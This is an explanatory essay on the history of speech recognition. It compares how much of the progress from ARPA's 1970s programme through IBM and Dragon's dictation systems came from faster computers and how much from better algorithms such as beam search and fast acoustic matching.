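# Speech recognition since the 1970s: how far progress came from computing power and how far from algorithms

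## Error rates, computing power and what counts as an algorithmic gain

Speech recognition is the automatic conversion of spoken language into written words. In 1952 engineers at Bell Labs described a machine that recognised the ten digits, spoken by one particular person, with 97 to 99% accuracy. Recognising ordinary speech took much longer. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, date the first large push to 1971, when ARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a five-year programme to build recognisers with a 1,000-word vocabulary. A family of statistical models dominated the field by the 1990s. Around 2012 neural networks, which learn many adjustable weights from examples, overtook the main component of those models.

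Error rates fell over these decades while computers became vastly faster, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from computing power and how much from better algorithms. Separating the two requires first a way to count errors, then a common unit for the gains from each.

### Word error rate

The standard count is the word error rate, or WER:

WER = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / words actually spoken

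Suppose someone says "please move the meeting with Anna to ten on Monday" and the recogniser prints "please do move the meeting with Hannah to ten Monday". It has inserted "do", substituted "Hannah" for "Anna" and deleted "on". That makes three errors over the ten words spoken, a word error rate (WER) of 30%. Comparing the two sentences position by position would mark eight words wrong, because the inserted "do" shifts most of the words after it by one place. Scoring programs therefore first find the alignment that needs the fewest edits.

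Inserted words count as errors but don't add to the number of words in the reference transcript, so a bad enough recogniser can score above 100%. Jurafsky and Martin give a real example from a telephone call in which "phone upstairs last night" was transcribed as "form of stores last night". The recogniser made ten errors in the full 13-word utterance, for a WER of 76.9%. WER also counts every missing word equally, so losing "Tuesday" counts the same as losing "of", even though losing "Tuesday" is more likely to make someone miss an appointment.

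A word error rate means little without the name of the test. Jurafsky and Martin list rough figures for the best systems of about 2023–24: 1.4% on clean recordings of audiobooks, 5.8% on Switchboard (a collection of US telephone conversations between strangers), 11% on calls between family members, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. People speak more slowly and clearly when reading aloud than when talking to each other. For much of the field's history, researchers reduced the error rate on one kind of speech and then moved to a harder kind, where it rose again.

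Comparisons over time work best within one test, and the usual measure is the relative reduction, which is the fall in error as a fraction of the earlier error. Going from 20% to 15% is a relative reduction of 25%. Even this measure can mislead if the scoring changed. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, rescored the stored output of several recognisers with corrected reference transcripts and more forgiving rules, such as no penalty for leaving out "uh-huh". The error rate of an IBM research system fell from 4.63% to 2.30%, a relative reduction of 50%, although the recogniser had not changed. A difference of a point or two between papers with different scoring may therefore come entirely from the scoring.

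### The parts of a classical recogniser

From the 1980s until the middle of the 2010s most recognisers shared one design, and one formula describes it:

W\* = argmax P(A|W) P(W)

Here A is the sound, W is a candidate string of words, and "argmax" means the candidate that makes the product largest. The goal is to find the words with the highest P(W|A), the probability of the words given the sound, but this probability is difficult to model directly. Bayes' rule states that P(W|A) equals P(A|W) times P(W), divided by P(A). P(A) is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking and can be left out.

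The first factor, P(A|W), is the acoustic model, which scores how well the sound fits the candidate words. The second, P(W), is the language model, which scores how probable those words are before the sound is considered. Frederick Jelinek said in his 2009 lecture *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that both names came from the IBM group he led from 1972. Each model can make up for the other's errors. Suppose the sound fits "move the meat in" slightly better than "move the meeting", by 3 to 2, but the language model rates "move the meeting" 50 times as probable. The products are 3 and 100, so the recogniser prints "move the meeting". The usual language model of the period gave each word a probability based only on the one or two words before it. Researchers estimated these probabilities by counting word sequences in a large body of text.

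*The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* (Gales and Young, 2008) describes the standard acoustic model. Every 10 milliseconds, the recogniser takes a slice of sound about 25 milliseconds long and reduces it to around 40 numbers that summarise its spectrum, so a second of speech becomes a hundred lists of numbers. A pronunciation dictionary breaks each word into phones, the basic sounds of the language, such as the three in "bat". English needs about 40 phones.

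The hidden Markov model (HMM) connects the two by treating each phone as a short chain of states, usually three. At every 10-millisecond step, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, with a certain probability for each, and the resulting state produces a list of 40 numbers. The states are called hidden because the recogniser has only the numbers and has to infer the states from them. The model can handle different speaking speeds because a speaker who drags out the vowel in "bat" keeps it in the vowel's states for more steps. To score one path through the states, the program multiplies all the probabilities along it. The model makes the crude assumption that the sound at each step depends only on the current state, not on the sounds that came before.

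Researchers relaxed the assumption by giving each phone a separate model for each pair of neighbouring phones, because the "oo" in "mood" differs from the "oo" in "cool". With 40 phones, that makes 64,000 possible models, far too many to estimate from the available recordings, so they pooled similar states until between 1,000 and 10,000 remained.

A recognizer must also estimate how probable a given list of 40 numbers is in a given state. Until about 2011, recognizers did this with a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, note that GMMs are fairly easy to fit to data and, with enough bells, can match any distribution as closely as one likes. But GMMs describe some kinds of data inefficiently. For points close to the surface of a sphere, a GMM needs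 a great many bells, while a more suitable model needs only a few parameters. Hinton and colleagues thought speech also had a simple underlying structure, because a small number of movements in the mouth and throat produce it.

A neural acoustic model does the same job by taking several neighbouring slices of sound at once and putting out a probability for every HMM state. This is the probability of the state given the sound, but the HMM requires the probability of the sound given the state, so the recogniser divides by how common each state is in the training data. The rest of the recogniser stays the same, and engineers call the result a hybrid system. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) saw its great advantage as carrying over decades of work on HMM recognisers.

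The decoder handles the remaining task, the search for W\*. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words there are about 10^37 possible ten-word sentences, too many for any computer ever to score. The decoder therefore builds candidates piece by piece and drops those that look unpromising, a step called pruning. It cannot recover a dropped candidate, even if that candidate was the right one. Heavier pruning makes the recogniser faster and, past some point, less accurate.

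### Recognition compute and training compute

More computing power can make a finished recogniser more accurate by letting it prune less. This is recognition compute, the computing power needed to transcribe speech with a finished model, and it is used again for every sentence. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to fit the model's parameters, which the developer does once per model.

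Two units measure the computing demands of speech recognition. "Times real time" is processing time divided by the length of the speech, so at 10 times real time, one minute of speech takes ten minutes to process. MIPSS, the unit used in the 1970s, stands for millions of machine instructions per second of speech. It measures the demands of the program, while times real time also depends on the speed of the machine. A program that needs 30 MIPSS runs at 30 times real time on a machine that executes a million instructions per second, and at 3 times real time on a machine ten times as fast.

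Limited computing power for recognition mostly affected which problems researchers attempted. Gales and Young say it led work in the 1980s to concentrate on two easy versions of the problem: large vocabularies for a single speaker who paused after each word, or small vocabularies for any speaker. Dragon Systems, which sold dictation software, looked for simplified algorithms that gave good accuracy for the computation they needed, because its products had to keep up with a speaker on an ordinary desktop computer.

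A shortage of computing power limits research more in training than in decoding. A researcher with a slow decoder can run it overnight and still find out whether an idea works, but a model too big to train has no error rate to report. Jurafsky and Martin say the larger hybrid systems of around 1990 were "too slow to train on the CPUs of that era" (CPUs are ordinary processors). Hinton and colleagues attribute the same delay to both hardware and learning algorithms, saying neither was good enough for networks with many layers. The disagreement matters because it determines how much of the later success to credit to computing power.

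### Putting algorithms and computers in one unit

The compute-equivalent gain expresses an improvement in method as an amount of computing power. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term to compare techniques for improving AI systems after their initial training, but the procedure can also be applied to speech recognition. Two recognisers are trained with the same compute C, one by the old method and one by the new, and the new method gives a lower WER. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is the compute the old method would need to reach that lower WER. For example, if 100 units of compute give a WER of 25% with the old method and 20% with the new one, and the old method would need 1,600 units to reach 20%, the gain is 16.

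The last step is the hard one for historical systems, because it requires knowing how the old method would have improved with more compute, and often nobody ran that experiment. The old method may also level off before it reaches the new error rate. In that case no C′ exists, because no amount of computing power would let the old method match the new one.

Davidson and colleagues separated the compute used once to train a system from the compute used to run it, and the same distinction matters in speech recognition. A better pruning rule can cut recognition compute tenfold without changing training compute. An efficiency gain in one kind of compute should therefore not be added to growth in the other.

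The gain from a new algorithm may also depend on how much compute is available. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat it as a function of compute instead of a single number. They trained small text-predicting networks of two designs, the LSTM (an older design that reads a sequence step by step) and the Transformer (from 2017, which handles the whole sequence at once). The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. This gain is scale-dependent, so a researcher limited to small machines would have seen only its lower values. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, allow for a more extreme case, in which a new method does worse than the old one at low compute and much better at high compute.

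An algorithmic gain is a change of method that lowers the compute needed to reach a given WER on a given test under given scoring rules. A faster chip doesn't count, even if it was designed for speech. More training data is harder to classify. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) treats the extra data that a bigger model requires as part of scaling up, along with compute. That is the sensible choice for speech too, though a method that makes a new kind of data usable arguably deserves some of the credit.

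The same paper treats the two sources of progress as multiplying. If computers give 256 times as many operations and each operation does 16 times as much good, the effect is that of 4,096 times the compute under the old method. Factors that multiply have logarithms that add, so one can divide up the total by taking logarithms:

algorithmic share = log(gain) / (log(gain) + log(growth in compute))

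In this invented example, the new method is worth a factor of 16, or 2 to the power 4, and compute grew by a factor of 256, or 2 to the power 8. The algorithmic share is therefore 4/(4+8), or one third, whatever the base of the logarithm. The share does depend on the scale at which the method is tested. If the method had been worth a factor of only 2 on the older, smaller computers, the share measured there would be 1/(1+8), or one ninth, for the same invention and the same growth in compute.

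### The claim and its rival

The claim to test is that fields short of computing power owe most of their progress to better algorithms. If so, their algorithmic share should be above one half. For comparison, Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that algorithmic gains were 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains. That would be an algorithmic share of between one third and one half if both gains are measured on a logarithmic scale.

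The claim draws on the old idea that necessity is the mother of invention, which Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* applied to AI companies short of chips in April 2026. Economists have a more careful version, in which researchers direct their effort to the work that their resources make most productive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that recent AI algorithms work best at large scale because their inventors could count on compute growing. Inventors who expected a long shortage of compute might have looked for algorithms that do well on small machines.

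The rival claim is that algorithms improve when compute does. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may come from rising compute, which increases the gains from methods that work better at larger scale. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) also points out that researchers need compute to run the experiments they use to develop and check new algorithms.

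The two claims conflict less directly than they seem to, because a share is a ratio and doesn't measure the size of the gain. Suppose one field's computing power doubles over some period while its algorithms improve fourfold. Its algorithmic share is two thirds. If another field gets a million times the computing power and algorithms a thousand times better, its share is only one third, although its algorithmic gain is far larger. A high share in the years when speech recognition had little computing power would therefore fit the first claim as worded, but it wouldn't show that scarcity made anyone more inventive. Showing that would also require knowing how large the gains were and whether the better methods came while machines were slow or only after faster ones had arrived.

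## Harpy and the ARPA speech programme, 1971–1976

ARPA's speech programme is a good first case because its researchers reported how much computation their systems used as well as their error rates, and because they worked on very slow machines. In 1971 a study group led by the computer scientist Allen Newell planned the programme. The group wanted machines that could understand connected speech, meaning speech without pauses between words. Hardly anyone had experience with such machines, but the group set numerical targets for 1976 and gave the project "a moderate chance of success".

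Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues reproduce the programme's targets in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. A recogniser had to handle 1,000 words from many cooperative speakers of General American English, in a quiet room, with a good microphone and slight tuning to each speaker. Its designers could partly choose the vocabulary and could restrict users to an artificial grammar and a narrow task. Semantic errors, in which the machine misunderstood the request, had to occur in fewer than 10% of sentences. If a user asked a library database "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", the recogniser could mishear a word as long as it sent the database the right query.

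The study group also set a target speed of a few times real time on a computer that executes 100 million instructions per second. *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy's 1977 review of the work at Carnegie Mellon University, converts this to about 300 million instructions per second of speech (MIPSS). Carnegie Mellon's computers were much slower. *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Baker, 1975) reports that the Dragon recogniser ran at 48 to 174 times real time on a PDP-10. Reddy reports that the same tests took 14 to 50 MIPSS, which implies that the PDP-10 executed about 0.3 million instructions per second, less than 1/300 of the speed the group had specified. A recogniser that used the full 300 MIPSS would have needed about 17 minutes on the PDP-10 for each second of speech.

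### Four recognisers at Carnegie Mellon

Carnegie Mellon built four main recognisers during the programme. The figures below combine the results that Reddy, Baker and Erman and colleagues give.

| Recogniser | Test | Errors | Cost (MIPSS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-I (1972) | Five tasks of 24 to 194 words, one speaker | 45% of words | 3–15 |
| Dragon (1974) | Same recordings as Hearsay-I | 17% of words | 14–50 |
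| Harpy (1976) | 1,011 words, five speakers | 3% of words, 5% semantic | 28 |
| Hearsay-II (1976) | 1,011 words, one speaker | 9% semantic | 85 |

Hearsay-I divided the work among separate programs for sound, grammar and meaning. These exchanged guesses through a shared store called a blackboard, and the recogniser always extended whichever word sequence looked best so far. For spoken chess moves, the program for meaning was a chess program that listed and rated the legal moves. Hearsay-I's designers had trained it carefully for chess, where it got only 7% of words wrong, at 2 MIPSS. The 45% in the table makes Hearsay-I look worse than it was in normal use. That figure comes from a comparison with Dragon by Bruce Lowerre, a graduate student, who switched off the program for meaning because Dragon had nothing equivalent. Hearsay-I then missed 31% of the words even in chess.

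Dragon combined grammar and pronunciation in one hidden Markov model, a network of states in which every permitted sentence was a path. On the same 102 utterances, Dragon identified 83% of the 578 words and Hearsay-I 55%. These scores ignore inserted words, so the true word error rates may be higher than 17% and 45%. Dragon was more accurate but needed 3.5 to 7 times as much computer time as Hearsay-I according to Baker's timings, and 5 to 10 times as much according to Reddy.

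Lowerre then built Harpy from the design choices that seemed to have worked best in the two earlier systems. It kept Dragon's single network but searched only a small part of it for each sentence. Harpy met the targets with half the permitted semantic error and less than a tenth of the permitted computation. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the summary report of the project's steering committee, records that it got 91% of whole sentences right.

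Hearsay-II was the group's main research effort over the same years. It kept the separate programs and the blackboard, and was much more flexible about when each program ran and which part of the sentence it worked on. Reddy describes it as 2 to 20 times slower than Harpy. Erman and colleagues report amounts of computation for the two systems in the final test that differ by a factor of three.

The table's word error rates, 45% for Hearsay-I and 3% for Harpy four years later, are not directly comparable because the two systems faced different speakers, vocabularies and grammars. A bigger vocabulary doesn't always make a task harder. Erman and colleagues found that Hearsay-II misunderstood 20.6% of sentences with a 250-word vocabulary and a fairly free grammar, but only 11.8% with all 1,011 words and a tight grammar. A tight grammar leaves few possible words at each point in the sentence,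 even when the vocabulary is large.

The same problem affects comparisons with the other institutions in the programme. Bolt Beranek and Newman's travel-planning system, HWIM, had 56% semantic error at 500 MIPSS, and System Development Corporation's data-retrieval system had 76% at 92 MIPSS. Both look much worse than Harpy, but Harpy's grammar allowed an average of 33 possible next words, against 196 for HWIM and 105 for the data-retrieval system. Even these averages are a poor guide to difficulty. Jelinek calls this kind of average a "false measure", and his group at IBM replaced it with perplexity, which takes the probability of each choice into account.

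Two comparisons are reasonably fair. Dragon and Hearsay-I were tested on identical recordings, and Harpy and Hearsay-II on the same task and grammar. But Hearsay-II's official result came from only 22 sentences spoken by one man, so its 9% semantic error rate amounts to two misunderstood sentences. Harpy's came from 184 sentences spoken by three men and two women.

### Exhaustive search and beam search

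Dragon and Harpy both looked for the best path through a network, and most of the difference in cost came from how they did it. Dragon's method always finds the best path. Every 10 milliseconds, the program visits every state in the network. For each state it considers all the states that lead there, multiplies the score of each by the probability of the move, and keeps the largest product. It then multiplies this by the probability of the current sound in the new state, and stores a pointer to the state that the best path came from. In symbols:

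γ(t, j) = max over i of [γ(t−1, i) × a(i, j)] × b(j, t)

Here γ(t, j) is the score of the best path that reaches state j at step t, a(i, j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and b(j, t) is the probability of the sound at step t in state j. At the end of the utterance, the program follows the pointers backwards to recover the words.

This procedure, called dynamic programming, covers every sentence in the grammar without listing them. If two paths arrive in the same state at the same moment, anything that follows will change both scores by the same factor, so the program can discard the path with the worse score. The work therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the utterance. But the program updates every state at every step, including states that are implausible given the sound. For a six-second request in Baker's largest task, which had 2,356 states, that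 comes to about 1.4 million updates.

Baker found that one formula predicted Dragon's running time to within about 3%:

recognition time = utterance length × (20.9 + 0.067 × number of states)

The 20.9 is a fixed amount of processing time, mostly spent comparing each slice of sound with stored examples. The other term is the search time. For the chess task, with 410 states, the formula gives 48.4 times real time, and Baker measured 48.0. For the largest task, with 2,356 states, it gives 178.8, and the measured figure was 173.8. Searching the network took a little over half the time in chess and almost nine tenths in the largest task, so with a richer grammar or a bigger vocabulary, the search soon took up nearly all the processing time.

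Harpy's network for the 1,011-word task had 15,000 nodes. Baker's formula gives 1,026 times real time for a network of that size, or about 300 MIPSS. At that rate, the PDP-10 would have needed about 44 minutes for a typical test sentence of 2.6 seconds. At Harpy's actual 28 MIPSS, it would have needed about four minutes.

Harpy saved most of this time through a form of pruning called beam search. The program keeps a list of active states, each with the best path to it and that path's score. When the next piece of sound comes in, it moves from the active states to their successors and ignores the rest of the network. It scores each successor by adding the score of the new match to the best score among the paths that lead there. Then it drops every state that scores more than a fixed margin below the best one on the new list.

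Suppose the best path has 100 points and the margin is 15. States with 93 and 88 points stay on the list. The program drops a state with 80 points, and with it every sentence that would have continued from there. The list has no fixed length, so the program examines many states when a speaker mumbles and only a few when one path is far ahead. Harpy typically had to match about 3% of the nodes in its network. Like other pruning, beam search can lose the right sentence, here when one badly spoken word puts that sentence's score below the best by more than the margin. Harpy's developers had no theory for setting the margin and adjusted it by trial and error.

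Lowerre's doctoral thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), lists further reductions in computation. Dragon updated its network a hundred times per second, so a speech sound lasting a tenth of a second required ten updates. Harpy first cut the recording into segments and updated the network once per segment. It also merged duplicate parts of the network and avoided comparing every slice of sound with every stored speech sound.

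Lowerre also moved some work out of recognition. Neighbouring words affect each other's pronunciation, and a program that applies rules for this while someone is speaking has to apply them repeatedly. Harpy's compiler built the rules into the network beforehand. Compiling the 1,011-word network took 13 hours on a faster model of the PDP-10, but the developers had to do this only once per grammar.

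Erman and colleagues, who included members of the Hearsay-II team, thought Harpy was accurate partly because it needed so little computation for each path. It could therefore keep doubtful paths alive for longer, and was less likely to discard the right sentence early. Test runs also needed less computation, which helped its developers debug and tune it much more thoroughly than any other system in the programme. Their third reason, unrelated to computation, is that Harpy had better rules for the junctions between words, a difference they call an accident of the two systems' histories.

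### The dispute over who won

Erman and colleagues judged Harpy the only system that clearly met ARPA's targets, but later accounts disagree about which approach won. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, and uses the ARPA competition as an example. In his account, one side drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, while the winning statistical side used hidden Markov models and "did much more computation".

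Dragon's results against Hearsay-I fit this description well, since Dragon had the more general method, used several times the computation and made far fewer errors. The 1976 results fit it badly, because Harpy used a third of the computation of Hearsay-II and about an eighteenth of HWIM's, and it depended on a hand-written grammar and pronunciation rules. Sutton has a better case on search, which the essay names, along with learning, as one of two methods that keep improving with more computing power. Harpy did search more of the possibilities than Hearsay-II could, but it was able to because its algorithm needed less computation, whereas Sutton's argument is about computers getting faster.

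Jelinek also sides with the hidden Markov model, calling Dragon "clearly the best" of the recognisers and Harpy the best of the rest. This is hard to support as a verdict on the competition, and makes more sense as a judgement about which idea had the better future. The published comparison of the final systems doesn't include Dragon, and the largest vocabulary in Baker's tests was 194 words. Jelinek was also speaking more than thirty years later, and had hired Baker at IBM. He misremembered some details, recalling a six-year programme and a task called Resource Management, when the programme ran for five years and Harpy's task was document retrieval.

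Reddy, who guided Baker's research and worked on Harpy with Lowerre, reports that Harpy dropped Dragon's transition probabilities, the a(i, j) in the formula above. He writes that the later systems "do not use the Markov Model" and no longer guarantee finding the best path. He credits Dragon with two lasting ideas: putting all the knowledge into one network, and delaying decisions until more of the sentence is available.

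Harpy lost little by dropping Dragon's transition probabilities, which Baker's thesis shows were default values. Each state had a 90% chance of staying put and a 10% chance of moving on, and the grammar treated all the routes into a given point as equally likely. Baker explained how to estimate better values from a large set of sentences, but the version under test did not do this. Harpy's success is therefore weak evidence against probabilities learned from data, which the programme never properly tried. Harpy is best described as Dragon's network with better acoustic matching and a search that needed much less computation, so Sutton and Jelinek are both partly right about where the winning design came from.

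### A gain in recognition compute

Exhaustive search of Harpy's network would have needed about 300 MIPSS by Baker's formula, and Harpy used 28, so the algorithmic gain was equivalent to about 11 times more computing power. Faster hardware cannot explain any of this gain, because both figures are in MIPSS. The two methods should have had similar accuracy, because they would have scored the same paths and exhaustive search would only have recovered the sentences that the beam lost. The estimate is rough because it extends the formula to a network six times larger than any Baker timed, and assumes that updating a node in Harpy's network took as much computation as updating a state in Dragon's. It may also be too low, since Lowerre had already shrunk the network by merging its repeated parts.

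The fall in error is harder to attribute to search. Reddy later thought that even Hearsay-I's design could have met ARPA's targets if its builders had known as much about the acoustics of speech in 1972 as they did by the end of the programme. Some of Harpy's advantage over Dragon must have come from this knowledge, and nobody published a test that separates its effect from that of search.

Harpy's developers achieved an elevenfold gain in a couple of years, when computing power was very scarce. Scarcity also seems to have guided their work, since they compiled knowledge into a network to examine more possibilities in the time available. But slow machines also held research back. Reddy blamed the field's slow progress on the number of possible designs. A recogniser involved 10 to 15 major decisions with 3 to 10 options each, which he estimated gave between a million and a hundred million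 combinations. Many of these choices could only be tested inside a complete working system, so every experiment used scarce computer time.

The whole gain was in the compute used for recognition. Harpy needed little training, since it used about 20 sentences from each new speaker and people supplied its grammar. A more efficient training method would therefore have saved its developers very little.

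## Dictation at IBM and Dragon, 1972–1997

According to Jelinek, IBM took up speech recognition because it worried that computers would advance until its customers no longer needed better ones. Somebody suggested that speech recognition would take "lots of computing cycles", and IBM started a research group in early 1972. The group soon had too little computing power. James and Janet Baker joined it from Carnegie Mellon, where James had built the Dragon research system, and designed a program for continuous speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary. Garfinkel, in *Enter the Dragon* (1998), reports that the program needed about an hour on an IBM 370 mainframe to decode one sentence. For a five-second sentence, that is about 720 times real time.

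In 1997 the Bakers' company sold a program that transcribed continuous speech on a home computer as fast as people spoke, with a far larger vocabulary. It still used a hidden Markov model for the sound and a statistical model for the word sequence. Huang and colleagues, including James Baker, wrote in 2014 that the basic learning and decoding algorithms had not changed substantially in 40 years.

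### Word counts in place of a grammar

IBM's first test sentences came from an artificial grammar, which produced sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." The grammar fixed the probability of every sentence. Its perplexity was about 7, which means that the uncertainty about each word was equal to that of a choice among seven equally likely words. Around 1978 the group moved on to sentences from IBM's office correspondence. Nobody knew the probabilities of these sentences, and a linguist in the group promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did.

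The computer designer John Cocke suggested a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it:

P(w1 … wk) ≈ P(w1, w2) × P(w3 | w1, w2) × … × P(wk | wk−2, wk−1)

The obvious way to estimate each factor is to divide one count by another. If "meeting on" occurs 50 times in a collection of text and "meeting on Monday" 10 times, the probability of "Monday" after "meeting on" is 0.2.

This estimate fails for any sequence that is missing from the text. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word sequences, while Tech Monitor put IBM's collection of correspondence at 25 million words, so the collection held at most one in 320,000 of the possible sequences. Most of the missing sequences are nonsense, but some are ordinary English. The estimate gives every missing sequence a probability of zero. A sentence containing one then also has a probability of zero, because the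 probabilities are multiplied together, and the recogniser could never print that sentence, however clearly someone said it.

Jelinek's group solved this by smoothing, which mixes the trigram estimate with estimates from shorter sequences:

P(w3 | w1, w2) = λ3 f(w3 | w1, w2) + λ2 f(w3 | w2) + λ1 f(w3)

Each f is a ratio of counts, and the weights λ add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and "meeting on Thursday" never occurs in the text. If "Thursday" follows 2% of all uses of "on" and makes up 0.1% of all words, its smoothed probability is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0061. That is small but not zero, so the recognizer can now choose the sentence if it fits the sound well.

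Comparing the sound with thousands of words while someone was speaking required the most computing power. Training compute was not the main obstacle, because fitting this model takes little more than counting.

### Real time by 1984

The group promised IBM's management real-time dictation by 1984, and kept the promise by making the task easier. Speakers had to pause between words. In continuous speech a new word can begin at any moment, and the recogniser has to allow for this at every step. Ravishankar's *Efficient Algorithms for Speech Recognition* (1996), a Carnegie Mellon thesis, gives the example of "It's a nice day", which can sound the same as "It son ice day". The group also trained a separate acoustic model for each user and limited the vocabulary to 5,000 words. An IBM summary from the time, *Speech Recognition by Statistical Methods*, gives real-time performance as the reason for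 both the pauses and the small vocabulary.

Even this easier task needed array processors, add-on machines that perform the same arithmetic on long lists of numbers. *Real-Time, Isolated-Word, Speech Recognition System for Dictation Transcription* (1984) reports that the recogniser typically got more than 94% of words right, not counting words outside its vocabulary.

Within about two years IBM had a 5,000-word recogniser running on a desktop computer, the PC AT, with extra boards built around an IBM signal-processing chip. The group called it Tangora, after a champion typist who had managed 147 words a minute for an hour. In 1987 it extended the vocabulary to 20,000 words, using four sets of boards instead of two. Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues, in *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer*, compared the two versions on sentences from business documents:

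| Test sentences | Error, 5,000-word version | Error, 20,000-word version |
|---|---|---|
| All words in the smaller vocabulary | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| All words in the larger vocabulary | 10.2% | 5.4% |

The extra 15,000 words reduced accuracy only slightly on the first set, although they included more similar-sounding words that the recogniser could confuse. The smaller version's vocabulary lacked 6.2% of the words in the second set. Its error rate was higher than that because each wrong word also made the trigram model worse at predicting the words that followed.

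The test conditions made these error rates somewhat lower than they would have been in ordinary use. All seven speakers belonged to the research group, they read aloud, and the larger version was tested only on words in its vocabulary. Each speaker had first spent about 20 minutes reading 100 training sentences. They spoke at about one word a second, less than half the speed of the typist. At that pace the larger version took 0.94 seconds to process each second of speech, so it only just kept up. Averbuch and colleagues noted that more boards would make it faster and more accurate.

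### The fast acoustic match

Tangora could handle 20,000 words on this hardware partly because it did not score most of them in detail. A quick test, the fast acoustic match, first compared the sound with every word in the vocabulary using crude models and produced a short list of candidates. The language model then rated these candidates, and a detailed acoustic match scored the promising ones. Unlike Harpy's beam search, the fast match could rule out a word before the recogniser had scored it in detail.

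If the vocabulary has N words, the crude test costs c per word, the detailed one costs C, and K words pass the first test, then:

cost with fast match = N × c + K × C

Suppose the detailed test takes 100 units of computation per word, the crude test takes 2, and 200 of the 20,000 words pass the crude test. The total is 60,000 units, about 33 times less than the 2 million needed to test every word in detail. However short the list, the saving can never exceed the ratio of the detailed test's computation to the crude test's, here 50, because the crude test still has to cover the whole vocabulary. In Tangora, the fast match ran on three of the four sets of boards, two of which also ran the detailed match.

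### Dragon's products for ordinary computers

The Bakers left IBM in 1979, frustrated that it would not test speech recognition with real users, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. Janet Baker told Garfinkel that IBM could have done "simpler things" with much less computing power.

Huang and colleagues write that Dragon's simplified algorithms stood out for their performance relative to cost, not for a lower error rate. This judgement is easier to believe because one of those colleagues, James Baker, led the development of Dragon's main product and had reason to claim more for it.

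Response times fell quickly in Dragon's early tests. *Large Vocabulary Natural Language Speech Recognition in Software*, by Baker and Baker, reports that in July 1984 a recogniser for 1,277 separately spoken words took an average of 22 seconds to respond on a PC with a 4.5 MHz processor. By November 1985 the response time was 1.5 seconds with 2,000 words, on a newer 6 MHz chip. Accuracy rose from 87.7% to 92.9%, though the task and speaker were different. The newer chip's clock was only a third faster, but the chip also did more per clock cycle, so the figures do not separate its effect from that of better software.

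Dragon's work on continuous speech gives clearer evidence that progress came from software. In 1989 Baker and Baker planned to run their continuous speech recognizer on a workstation with several processors. A year later Janet Baker reported in *Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition Prototype* that a 1,000-word system, which had been expected to need a PC and four additional processors, ran in real time on a single Intel 80486. Dragon's version of the fast match, called rapid match, had cut the computation about tenfold. In *A Rapid Match Algorithm for Continuous Speech Recognition*, Gillick and Roth found that the total computation seemed to grow more slowly than the vocabulary, so that larger vocabularies would need only moderately better hardware.

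DragonDictate, which Dragon introduced in 1990, still required a pause after every word. Its successor, NaturallySpeaking, accepted continuous speech and went on sale in June 1997 for about $700. IBM's ViaVoice followed in August for $99. By the end of the year, NaturallySpeaking had sold about 29,000 copies and ViaVoice about 46,000. Garfinkel reported that most people could dictate more than 100 words a minute with such programs, at an accuracy of 95 to 99%.

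### Faster search in research recognisers

University and contract researchers mostly used faster computers to attempt harder tasks. Ravishankar estimates that the 1,000-word test of the late 1980s ran about ten times slower than real time. By 1995, radio news transcription, with an essentially unlimited vocabulary, ran about a hundred times slower than real time on workstations ten times as powerful. The computation for each second of speech had therefore grown about a hundredfold.

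A few researchers worked on speed instead. *Search Algorithms for Software-Only Real-Time Recognition with Very Large Vocabularies* (1993), by Nguyen, Schwartz and colleagues at Bolt Beranek and Newman, describes a two-pass search. The first pass goes through the sentence from beginning to end with simple models and records a score for each word that could end at each moment. The second works backward with more detailed models. At every point it can add to its own score the first pass's estimate for the speech it hasn't yet reached, so it can safely drop nearly all the alternatives.

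An ordinary beam search with 20,000 words took about 20 times real time. Splitting the search into a first pass and a detailed second pass let the whole system run in real time on a high-end workstation, about 20 times faster, with little loss of accuracy. The second pass took a sixtieth of real time, and the first pass used most of the rest.

Ravishankar's thesis started from Sphinx-II, one of the leading research recognisers, which stored each word as a separate chain of sounds. He merged the chains into a tree, so that "speech", "speed" and "speak" shared a branch until their last sound and the program scored the shared part only once. This made the search about five times faster. He then doubled that speed by adding a fast match, which predicted the likely sounds at each moment.

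The tree made recognition less accurate, in part because a trigram model is hard to apply to a branch that still stands for many words. Ravishankar therefore had the tree search produce a lattice, a compact record of the likely words at each point, with about 1,000 entries for a ten-second sentence. A further pass rescored these entries and found the best path through them, which restored the original accuracy. The complete system was eight times faster than Sphinx-II. It also used a quarter of the memory, because Ravishankar left most of the language model on disk and stored the acoustic model's probabilities less precisely. With a 20,000-word vocabulary, it still took three times as long as the speech itself on a fast workstation.

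### Faster processors or cheaper algorithms

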